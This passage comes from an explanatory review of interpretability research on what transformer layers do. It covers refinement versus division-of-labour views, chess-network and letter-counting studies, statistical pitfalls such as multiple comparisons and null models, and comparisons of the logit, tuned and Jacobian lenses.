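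These null results are some evidence against the view that a model's layers carry out the steps of a problem one after another. They are weaker evidence against the four-stage view, because each stage could take up a fixed share of the network however hard the problem is.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* suggests that the earlier studies missed an effect because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. It tested models on short stories about families, in which the model must combine two to ten relations to name another, such as "grandson". The answer is always a single token, so the researchers knew which token to examine. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no difference.

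A patching experiment suggested the same. The researchers changed one relation in a story, for instance from "brother" to "father", then restored the original vector at one layer and position to see where the information about that relation had gone. In longer stories, this information generally left its original position at an earlier layer, so more layers took part in moving information between tokens.

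This is limited evidence for adaptive depth. The patching used at most 30 stories per setting, and the accuracy result has a simple alternative explanation. Models get more of the short stories right, and a curve that ends higher tends to show a visible rise at an earlier layer, even if both curves start to rise at the same layer.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 such stories. The effect was clearer when they let all the weights change. Accuracy on longer chains then rose at later layers, as expected if the models compute in steps. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers made only small adjustments to the attention weights, the models kept their general ability and coped with longer stories, but the depth at which the answer appeared hardly depended on the length of the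 chain.

Csordás and colleagues similarly found that, in a few arithmetic examples, small models they trained from scratch used more layers for later steps, while a Llama model with additional training on arithmetic mostly did not. Transformers can evidently learn to spread the steps of a problem over their layers. Ordinary training on general text seems to produce this only weakly, perhaps because the same layers also have to handle every other kind of text.

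### Correct chess moves that disappear

A chess network provides the clearest example of late layers doing something other than refining. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer that represents each of the 64 squares as a token and assigns a probability to every legal move. They adapted the logit lens to read a complete set of move preferences from any layer, then had the layers play each other in a tournament.

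Playing strength rose throughout, but unevenly. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, the readout of the unprocessed input scored 351. The first six layers raised this to 993, the next five only to 1,082, and the last four to 2,268. The general rise is consistent with the refinement view, under which the model's guess at the best move should improve at each layer.

The move preferences themselves fit the idea of a sharpening guess less well. Their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, stayed about constant, though it should fall as a guess becomes more confident. Sandmann and colleagues also compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of move pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.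 It stayed near 0 through the middle layers and rose only towards the end. But most legal moves in a position are bad, so disagreement about the bad moves could keep τ low even while the rankings converge on the good ones.

In one puzzle, a forced mate in two moves, the readout's top choices were first queen moves, then captures, then checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. Only the final output had the correct move, a knight sacrifice. All the earlier choices lose, and it is hard to see any of them as a rough version of the sacrifice.

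In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call "forgotten puzzles", the right move appeared in a middle layer but was not the network's final choice. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, all from positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead.

In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still in first place just before the last feed-forward network, which suggests that it wasn't just a lucky hit among the many readouts per puzzle. There was also evidence that the network had looked ahead. Earlier research had found a connection in Leela's attention that passes information about a later move in the winning line back to the first move. In 61.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect on the right move than cutting all 4,095 others in the same attention head.

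The late layers seem to favour safe play. The right move led to a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3 percent. To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues added a fixed vector to the stream at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, or about 6,200. Random vectors helped far less in a general collection of 10,000 puzzles.

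This is good evidence that caution keeps the network from choosing the right move, but weaker evidence that the steering undoes one specific override. In the general collection, the same change also led the network to solve 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The network gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that it used to get right. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a more aggressive network would do better on them whatever had caused its earlier mistakes.

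These results are consistent with the finding that each layer lowers the loss on average. The last layer alone adds about 600 Elo points, so its changes must usually help. But if "refinement" includes cases where a winning sacrifice gives way to a quiet move that misses the win, the word covers any change at all. Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on only one network, which, unlike a language model, receives the whole board at once.

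### Letter counts that don't reach the output

A similar claim about language models rests on weaker evidence. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet at most layers, probes on the word's last token predicted the correct count with more than 80 percent accuracy, even when the model's answer was wrong.

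Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count and that a few late components then suppress it. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4 percentage points of suppression to the feed-forward network in the second-to-last layer, 9 to the last layer's attention, and 8 to its feed-forward network. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward network accounts for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters behaved similarly.

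Their measure of suppression can rise even if no layer lowers the score of the right count. On about 100 questions that the model got wrong, they subtracted the probability of the right answer from that of the model's answer and tracked this gap through the layers. The gap has to be positive at the end, because the model preferred the wrong answer. If the logit lens gives hardly any probability to numbers at the start, the gap will begin close to zero and must grow somewhere in between. In a patching test, one attention head in Qwen's last layer did push the scores away from the right answer, which gives some causal support for suppression, but the effect was modest.

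Another possible explanation is that part of the information never arrives in a usable form. In the same data, the probes for Qwen2.5-3B were clearly less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the end of the word. In Leela, the network's own output step picks the right move when applied to an earlier layer, so the network clearly could have used the answer in that form. In the counting study, only a separately trained probe finds the right answer. A better parallel to Leela in language models is the earlier tuned lens result, in which intermediate layers gave better answers than the last one when the prompt contained wrong examples.

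### What the late layers refine

Defenders of refinement can point out that much of this evidence supports their view. Csordás and colleagues describe the second half of the network as refining the next-token probabilities, and two of Lad and colleagues' four stages do something similar.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, extend the idea to the whole network and call it "Guess-then-Refine". They used the tuned lens on four models. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. The model later replaced about 80 percent of these early guesses. Gupta and colleagues count every such replacement as refinement, a definition broad enough to include both a change from "the" to "Paris" and Leela's change from a winning sacrifice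 to a quiet move.

Their work on multiple-choice questions offers better support. In the first half of the network, the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the ranking, and in the second half the model chose among them. To check this without a lens, Gupta and colleagues copied a vector from a run on a different task, whose answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the vector at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one. By the middle of the network, then, the vector already determines what kind of answer the model will give.

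Refinement should move from the right kind of answer to a particular answer, such as from "some city" to "Paris". This change also divides into two phases, which is how Gupta and colleagues describe it. It fits both views, so calling it "refinement" or "two phases" doesn't show which view is right.

Gupta and colleagues also report that easier tokens need less depth. Articles and prepositions reached the top of the ranking in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did, and the first token of a name reached it in a later layer than the tokens that followed. The result for articles and prepositions is not very surprising, because a readout that favors common tokens in early layers will get those tokens right early. The result for names is more interesting, although later tokens of a name are also easier to predict once the first one is in the text.

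The disagreement is mainly about the first half of the network. The gradient test on Pythia 6.9B favours refinement there too, but the cosines are so small that those layers could also be doing a lot of other work.

Removing early guesses would be a better test. If refinement starts in the first layers, removing the leading candidate at layer 10 should hurt the final answer more than removing an unrelated direction of the same size. If removing the candidate makes no difference, but removing a fact about the prompt ruins the answer, then refinement isn't a good description of the first half of the layers. It would also be a poor description of part of the second half if the leading candidate on ordinary text were often replaced by unrelated ones, as it was in the knight-sacrifice puzzle. It would be further evidence against a single improving guess if intermediate results of arithmetic appeared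 in order at increasing depth and later layers used them.

Evidence that layers from different stages can change places would count against the division of labour. Swapping neighbouring layers can't test this, but moving layer 8 of a 32-layer model to position 25 could. If the model performed about as well after that move as it does after neighbours are swapped, it would be hard to argue that the two depths have different jobs. It would also be hard to argue this if, in most other models, the influence of a skipped layer on later tokens faded evenly with depth instead of dropping abruptly as it does in Llama.

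## The view that the stories come from the method

Supporters of refinement and supporters of a division of labour disagree about what role "France" plays at layer 22, but both assume that it reveals something about the model. Sceptics first want to know what story the same people would tell if they used the same readout on a network that can't answer the question. If that story would be just as good, the quality of the original story is no evidence for either view.

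*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the most complete case for this view. It argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate that can be wrong by chance, so researchers should test it against explicit alternatives.

### A dead fish in a brain scanner

The title refers to a 2009 experiment by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. For each voxel, one of the small blocks that make up the image, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Several voxels in the salmon's brain cavity passed a threshold of p < 0.001. If the photographs had no effect, a given voxel would pass this threshold less than once in a thousand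 tries.

But a typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so around 130 should pass by luck. Neighbouring voxels also have similar values, so the lucky ones are likely to form clusters that look like active brain regions. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds. About a quarter of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 reported results without such a correction.

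Layer studies can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a 12-layer model represents whether a film review is positive. At each layer, the researcher takes the 50 directions along which the vectors vary most and tests whether each one correlates with the reviews' labels. That makes 600 tests. At p < 0.05, about $600 \times 0.05 = 30$ of them will pass even if none of the directions is related to sentiment.

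The 30 false hits won't be spread evenly across layers. If the tests were independent, there would be a 73 percent chance that some layer had at least five hits, twice the average, and the researcher might report that sentiment emerges there. In a real transformer the tests are not independent, because neighbouring layers share most of the running sum. A false hit at layer 5 will often recur at layers 6 and 7, where it looks like a concept that persists. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of $0.05/600 \approx 0.00008$, the chance of any false hit is at most 5 percent.

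*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran a similar test on BERT, an early transformer from Google, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some layer-and-direction pairs correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. The paper deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons and says these correlations would probably not survive it.

A simple probe on the same random network also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance, probably not by luck. A network with random weights still turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different vectors, and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which is which. The salmon is therefore only a partial analogy, because the random network does contain information about the text, while the fish had none about the photographs. The probe's accuracy still does not show that the network itself had computed the sentiment.

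### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The paper distinguishes four problems that people often lump together as "fragility":

1. Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or on a missing correction, as with the 30 false hits.
2. Misspecification, or poor fit: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A story with one concept per layer will fit badly if each layer handles dozens of unrelated things.
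3. Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. A mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with the first problem, and comparisons with random networks deal with much of the fourth. Researchers can at least expose poor fit by reporting how much error remains. None of these methods solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. If two explanations both fit perfectly, researchers can't choose between them by measuring fit more accurately.

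To define identifiability, the paper first asks researchers to specify which questions $q$ about the network an explanation should answer, which explanations $e$ they would accept, and how they measure error. The average error of an explanation is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two answers. A question might be what the model outputs for a prompt, or what it would output if someone changed layer 22. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest average error. Whether this holds depends on the questions and the candidates as well as on the network.

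Identifiability can fail through underspecification, where the data don't determine which of several predictive models is right. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect prompts about France, and in the training data, all the prompts about France mention wine and no others do. A probe that responds to France and one that responds to wine would both classify every training prompt correctly. If the researcher has the wine probe, "France" may seem to appear at layer 8 when only "wine" does. The paper's main remedy is to restrict the candidates, for instance to simple probes, but that wouldn't help here because the two probes are equally simple. Prompts about French cars and Chilean wine would help, because the two probes would respond to them differently.

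It can also fail through overdetermination, when several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour alone. In the paper's example, an input is either 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one copy is 1. Suppose A is at layer 10 and B is at layer 30. If a researcher removes B, the output stays correct for every input, so it looks as though the network has computed the answer by layer 10. Another researcher removes A and concludes that the network computes it at layer 30. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help choose between them, since each contains one component.

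A different intervention does separate the explanations. If the input is 0 and A is set to 1, the output becomes 1, but the explanation containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation containing only A, leaving only the one with both components. Further interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But the two paths in this example were known in advance. In a large network, where backup paths may operate only on some inputs, finding the interventions that separate the candidate explanations is an unsolved problem.

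### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A probe learns from labels that people supply. A sparse autoencoder gets no labels, so it might seem less likely to find meaning in a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

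- the ordinary trained model
- a version in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the original mean and variance of each weight matrix
- a version with random layers but the original starting vectors and unembedding
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation

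A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, basing each label on the texts that activated the feature most. It then used the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other texts. The score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia 6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near 0.5. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly. The autoencoders also reconstructed the vectors from trained and random networks about equally well. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the features came from training.

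The probable reason is that text is already sparse, since only a few of the many possible words or topics occur at any one point. Suppose a vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list that is mostly zeros and $D$ assigns a direction to each entry. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is still the same sparse list, and an autoencoder can be trained to look for it in the new vectors. Feed-forward networks do more than multiply by a matrix, but in experiments on small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that they preserve this sparse structure or add to it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in a transformer.

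One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens, which is low if the feature responds to one token and high if it responds to many. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random ones, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. The control had high entropy at every depth, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful. But in Pythia 6.9B, only the trained version had features that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that predicted their activity well.

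At layer 20 of a random version, one feature responded to the token "Stark", whether it came from Starkville, Tony Stark or a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The labelling model described the feature as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, but this explanation was unfounded because the examples shared only a string of letters. By contrast, a feature at layer 8 of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, and its label described economic concepts.

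These results undermine the use of sensible feature labels as evidence that a layer has learned the labeled concepts. But they support another part of the usual account of layers, that features in later layers depend less on single words.

### Smooth averages and sudden switches

Averaging can also create a pattern that no single prompt shows. In an invented example with ten prompts, the probability of the right answer jumps from 0 to 1 at a single layer for each prompt. The jump is at layer 11 for the first prompt, layer 12 for the second, and so on up to layer 20 for the tenth. The average probability then rises by 0.1 per layer, from 0.1 at layer 11 to 1 at layer 20. This looks as if each layer improved the guess a little, even though the probability for each prompt changed at only one layer.

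Ten prompts that each rose by 0.1 per layer would give the same average curve as ten that jumped from 0 to 1, one at each layer. The spread across prompts would tell the two cases apart. At layer 15 the average is 0.5 in both, but the standard deviation is 0.5 if the prompts jump and 0 if they rise together. The tuned lens's error on Pythia falls smoothly, but it is an average over many tokens, so the curve alone can't show whether individual predictions improve smoothly.

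Averaging over prompts is less likely to create a sudden jump than to hide one. The change in an average from one layer to the next equals the average of the individual changes, so a steep change in the average means that many prompts must have changed at the same layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report such a jump in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of 100 multiple-choice questions, using the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at each layer. They defined the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most.

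The published averages and standard deviations show some of what happened on single prompts. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the eventual answer of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B had an average rank of 2.42 at layer 24, close to the 2.5 expected from a random order. At layer 25 the average was 1.01, which over 100 questions means that the eventual answer ranked first on 99 and second on one. Since no rank can exceed 4, an average of 2.42 means that the eventual answer was below first place on at least 48 questions at layer 24. It therefore moved into first place at layer 25 on at least 47 questions, and probably on closer to 75.

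The change was less decisive in Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, the average rank improved from 2.72 to 1.97 at its hard decision layer, but the standard deviation barely fell, from 1.11 to 1.05, so many questions evidently hadn't settled. The definition would also pick out a layer in a random network, because every changing curve has a steepest step. The layer was the same on all four question sets for Qwen and Mistral, and on three of the four for Llama and Granite, which is better evidence that it means something.

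A rank can also jump when the probabilities hardly move, for instance when two options near 25 percent swap places. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) avoided this problem by tracking probabilities with the tuned lens, on five models and 11 datasets. The average probability of the final answer rose abruptly. The last changes in the top answer clustered at similar depths for questions the models got right and wrong. In multiple-choice questions, at least, the answer to many single prompts seems to change abruptly rather than gradually. This is a problem for the simplest version of refinement, in which every layer sharpens the answer a little.

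It is less clear that the model makes its decision at the switch. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled the options i, ii, iii and iv, the accuracy of Qwen's readouts on one dataset averaged 57 percent from layer 25 onwards, but its final accuracy was 77 percent. With letters, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. Layer 25 may be where the model converts a choice it has already made into a letter, in which case the readouts would not show when it made the choice. They acknowledge that they tracked only the exact labels, not alternatives such as "second" or "b".

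### Does BERT repeat the classical pipeline?

An earlier dispute about layers raised many of the same problems. Before neural networks became dominant, programs often analysed text in fixed steps. They labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, and then worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that the information for these steps appears in BERT's layers in the same order.

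They left BERT's weights fixed and trained a series of probes for each task, giving each probe access to one more layer than the last. Like the depth score of Csordás and colleagues, a task's expected layer is an average layer number, but it is weighted by how much each added layer improves the probe's score. On this measure, parts of speech came first, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles and coreference.

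Tenney and colleagues made more cautious claims than their title suggests. They called the work exploratory and noted that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it. The order held on average, but individual sentences often departed from it. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organization, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked", a step that on average comes after labelling entities.

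Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but disputed the interpretation. The tasks differ in how much text they involve; for example, a name usually spans a few neighbouring words, while a pronoun can be far from the noun it refers to. For several tasks, including coreference and parsing, the expected layer rose when examples spanned longer distances. So the order of the tasks may partly reflect distance rather than the type of linguistic knowledge.

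Averaging over examples can reverse the order of two tasks when their mixes of distances differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that parsing has an expected layer of 3 for short distances and 6 for long ones, while finding names has 4 and 7. Parsing comes earlier at both distances. But if 90 percent of the parsing examples are long and 90 percent of the name examples are short, the averages are 5.7 for parsing and 4.3 for names, which puts parsing later. Slobodkin and colleagues found such a reversal between these two tasks when they compared long-distance parsing examples with short-distance name examples.

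By varying the mix of distances, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of seven tasks. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so the measurements still rule out 96 percent of them, and some of the 196 require extreme mixes of examples. However, when the researchers gave both tasks in a pair the same mix, taken from one of the actual datasets, some pairs still changed places.

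The order also depends on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reproduced the order in GPT-2 with a standard probe, but a prompt-based method placed parts of speech in higher layers than semantic roles, sentence structure and coreference. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) found no conclusive support for the pipeline. Its probe also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and found stronger regularities than those based on layers alone.

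Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, looked at how well each layer predicts a hidden word, without training a probe. They largely confirmed that different layers hold different linguistic knowledge, but the layers that held grammar and meaning varied with the word's class.

Processing therefore seems likely to move roughly from simple to complex, but not to follow a fixed pipeline. In a pipeline, later steps also use the results of earlier ones, and measuring where a probe succeeds can't show that. Similar stories still appear, for example in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), which describes early layers that capture local features, middle layers that separate grammatical constructions, and later layers that refine them. Its evidence from probes,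 clustering and attention patterns can show where the constructions are easiest to tell apart, but not that later layers refine them.

### Building a null model

A good null model lacks the mechanism under study but is otherwise as similar to the real network as possible. Different null models answer different questions:

| Null model | How to build it | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Replace all the weights with random numbers | Whether the finding depends on training at all |
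| Random layers | Keep the starting vectors and randomize the layers | Whether the trained layers add anything to the information in single words |
| Reset block | Randomize only a few neighbouring layers | Whether the finding depends on those layers |
| Rotated vectors | Apply a random rotation to the vectors at one layer | Whether the finding depends on particular neurons or on the model's output format |
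| Early checkpoint | Use a copy saved early in training | Whether the finding appears before the model has acquired the ability |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the correct answers at random | Whether a probe could score as well by fitting noise |

Rotating the vectors preserves all their information, so a linear probe trained on the rotated vectors should do as well as before. Rotation therefore can't show whether training put the information there. It would, however, ruin the output of a logit lens.

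The researcher then applies the entire method to each null model, including any training of probes and any selection of the best layer. If there are $B$ null models, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as well as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. With only twenty null models, $p$ can fall below 0.05, and several kinds don't require retraining the language model, so the test is often practical for large models too.

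*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. When the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, though BERT's advantage over them grew in the later layers. The task was also easy for a random network, because the probe received an average over all the words in a sentence, and single words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review. The result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

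For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significantly better, and their advantage was much smaller than it had appeared in a comparison with guessing. Much of the information was already in the starting vectors and was still present after the random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors of Pythia 160M. The starting vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the end. Trained layers kept it slightly higher than random layers did, and the difference in the final layers was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers do contribute to the network's representation of space, but without a random baseline, researchers would have credited them with information that was already in the starting vectors.

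Researchers could test layer-by-layer stories in a similar way by shuffling the layers. Participants would receive the readouts for a prompt in either the true order or a random one, without knowing which, and would write a story about how the model reached its answer. If independent readers found both kinds of story equally convincing, then the true order of the layers did not make the stories more plausible.

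### What the sceptics' case doesn't cover

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself says that beating a random network is a low bar. Doing so shows that training made a difference, but supporters of refinement and of a division of labour both expect that, so the comparison can't decide between them. The story told about a network could be false even if the network does far better than any random one.

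The random-network results also vary with the method and the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones, and another in which label scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. They also point out that a random network performs a simple computation on its input, which an autoencoder might describe correctly. The features would then be real, but it would be a mistake to attribute them to training.

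Some researchers expect better methods to remove the false positives without new statistics. The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are themselves statistical remedies. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. A researcher can reasonably use a lens to hypothesize that a model passes through "France" on its way to "Paris", as long as a separate test follows.

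Defenders of layer stories can reply most strongly where such a test exists, because false positives from probes don't refute a claim that rests on interventions. If swapping "France" for "Italy" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", and random changes of the same size don't, it hardly matters that an autoencoder can find a "Stark" feature in a random network, since a random network wouldn't reliably answer "Paris". Some of the evidence for the other two views already includes such controls. For instance, Sandmann and colleagues compared the effect of their steering vectors on the chess network with that of random vectors.

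Interventions can have the same problem, since one family of causal methods can also produce explanations for random networks. Even a successful swap may fit more than one explanation. It would show that changing "France" at layer 22 is enough to change the answer, but the original prompt might also have led to "Paris" by a second path that didn't use that vector.

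## Whether a lens shows the model's computation or adds its own

A successful swap can fit more than one explanation, and a lens reading can fit even more, because reading a vector doesn't test what the vector does. A lens also does a small computation of its own, so when it ranks "France" first at layer 22, the word may come partly from the lens. One way to check is to apply several lenses to the same vectors, since any difference in the words they show must come from the lenses.

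### Three lenses on the same activations

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth. One prompt required the colour of Mars but did not name the planet. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" above it. The Jacobian lens, which the paper introduced, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

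The same activations can support different conclusions depending on the lens. From the tuned lens alone, a reader would conclude that the model had its answer before the halfway point and used the remaining layers to strengthen it, which fits the refinement view. Under the Jacobian lens alone, the model appears to work out the planet first and then its colour, which looks like computing in steps.

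As the tuned lens indicates, "red" can probably be predicted from the vector at layer 38. But the lens is trained to predict the model's output, whether or not the model has computed it by that layer. "Mars" did appear in the lens's ranking at some layers, below predictions of the output.

The logit lens has a different weakness. It assumes that every layer stores words in the format of the last one. Belrose and colleagues found that it fails entirely on some families of models, including BLOOM and OPT. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes in its summary of that work that the lens is also unreliable in early layers and biased towards certain tokens. If the lens's output changes from nonsense to sensible words across the layers, this may therefore show only that the format has come to match the lens.

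The choice of lens can also change when a computation seems to start. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gave a 12-layer model the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which it completed with "worst". The logit lens showed anything related to the answer only in the last three layers, while the tuned lens showed it six layers earlier. Two layers after that, the tuned lens decoded one part of the model to "opposite".

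Oskin concludes that the tuned lens exposes computation in the middle layers that the logit lens can't read. However, his comparison changed the position as well as the lens. He applied the logit lens only at the last position of the prompt, but applied the tuned lens to each layer's output at whichever position gave the reading that best fitted the task. Picking the best of about ten positions gives a lens more chances to show a relevant word by luck. It is therefore unclear how much of the six-layer shift is due to the lens, especially since the example is a single prompt on a model that Oskin designed to be easy to read.

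### How the Jacobian lens works

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry is the rate at which one number in an output vector changes when someone nudges one number in an input vector. For the Jacobian lens, the input is $h_\ell^{(t)}$, the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is $h_L^{(t')}$, the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The lens averages these tables:

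$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\ t,\ t'\ge t}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial h_L^{(t')}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}$$

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The result is one matrix per layer. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the method would be the ordinary logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, chosen to resemble language models' training data. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the published code also skips the first 16 positions of each text because those positions have unusual statistics.

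The Jacobian lens includes later positions because a model may use a concept long after the word that introduced it. The next word after "champagne" is unlikely to be "France", but the concept of France may well influence a word ten tokens later. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one text. According to Barez and colleagues, the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the Jacobian lens describes how a vector influences the outputs.

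This also makes the Jacobian lens different from a regression, which finds the straight-line rule that best predicts the final vector from the earlier one. Suppose the strength of "Mars" in the stream is always either 0 or 10, and a later layer adds one unit of "red" whenever the strength is above 5. A regression fits a line through the two cases and finds a slope of 0.1, so a lens based on it would show some "red" whenever "Mars" is present. But a tiny nudge at 0 or 10 doesn't move the strength past 5, so the local slope from "Mars" to "red" is zero in both cases. The Jacobian lens therefore shows only "Mars", which the running sum carries to the last layer.

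This is an advantage for reading what is in the stream at that layer, but it also means the lens can miss a real effect, since "Mars" does cause "red" in this example.

Researchers disagree about how much the two methods differ in practice. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the average Jacobian equals the regression slope if the activations follow a normal distribution. In the example, if the strength of "Mars" followed a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, some values would lie at the threshold, where a small change has a large effect, and both methods would give a slope of about 0.08.

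Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The result on the Mars prompt fits this objection. The Jacobian lens didn't skip ahead to the output as the tuned lens does, and it probably would have if the two methods nearly coincided. Yan and colleagues themselves measured larger errors in layers further from the output, and they offer this as the reason the lens fails in early layers.

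### What the averaging favours

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where $a(v)$ is the average size of its effect on the final vectors, $\rho_\tau(v)$ measures how similar the effect is at different later positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ measures how similar it is in different contexts. Both similarities run from 0 to 1. If a direction moves the final vector by $(2, 0)$ in half of all contexts and by $(-2, 0)$ in the other half, then $a$ is 2 but $\rho_c$ is 0. The lens ignores this direction completely, even though it has a strong effect in every context. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a text that announces "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process each concept differently.

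In tests on four open models, the lens's main directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions. So the lens favours concepts whose effects last, such as the topic of a document, over ones that change from word to word. Gurnee and colleagues believe that the middle layers hold a "workspace", a small set of concepts that many parts of the model can use. Part of their evidence is that the lens's top word in those layers tends to stay the same over neighbouring positions. The lens's bias towards lasting effects makes this persistence more likely, but doesn't by itself explain why it starts about a third of the way through the model.

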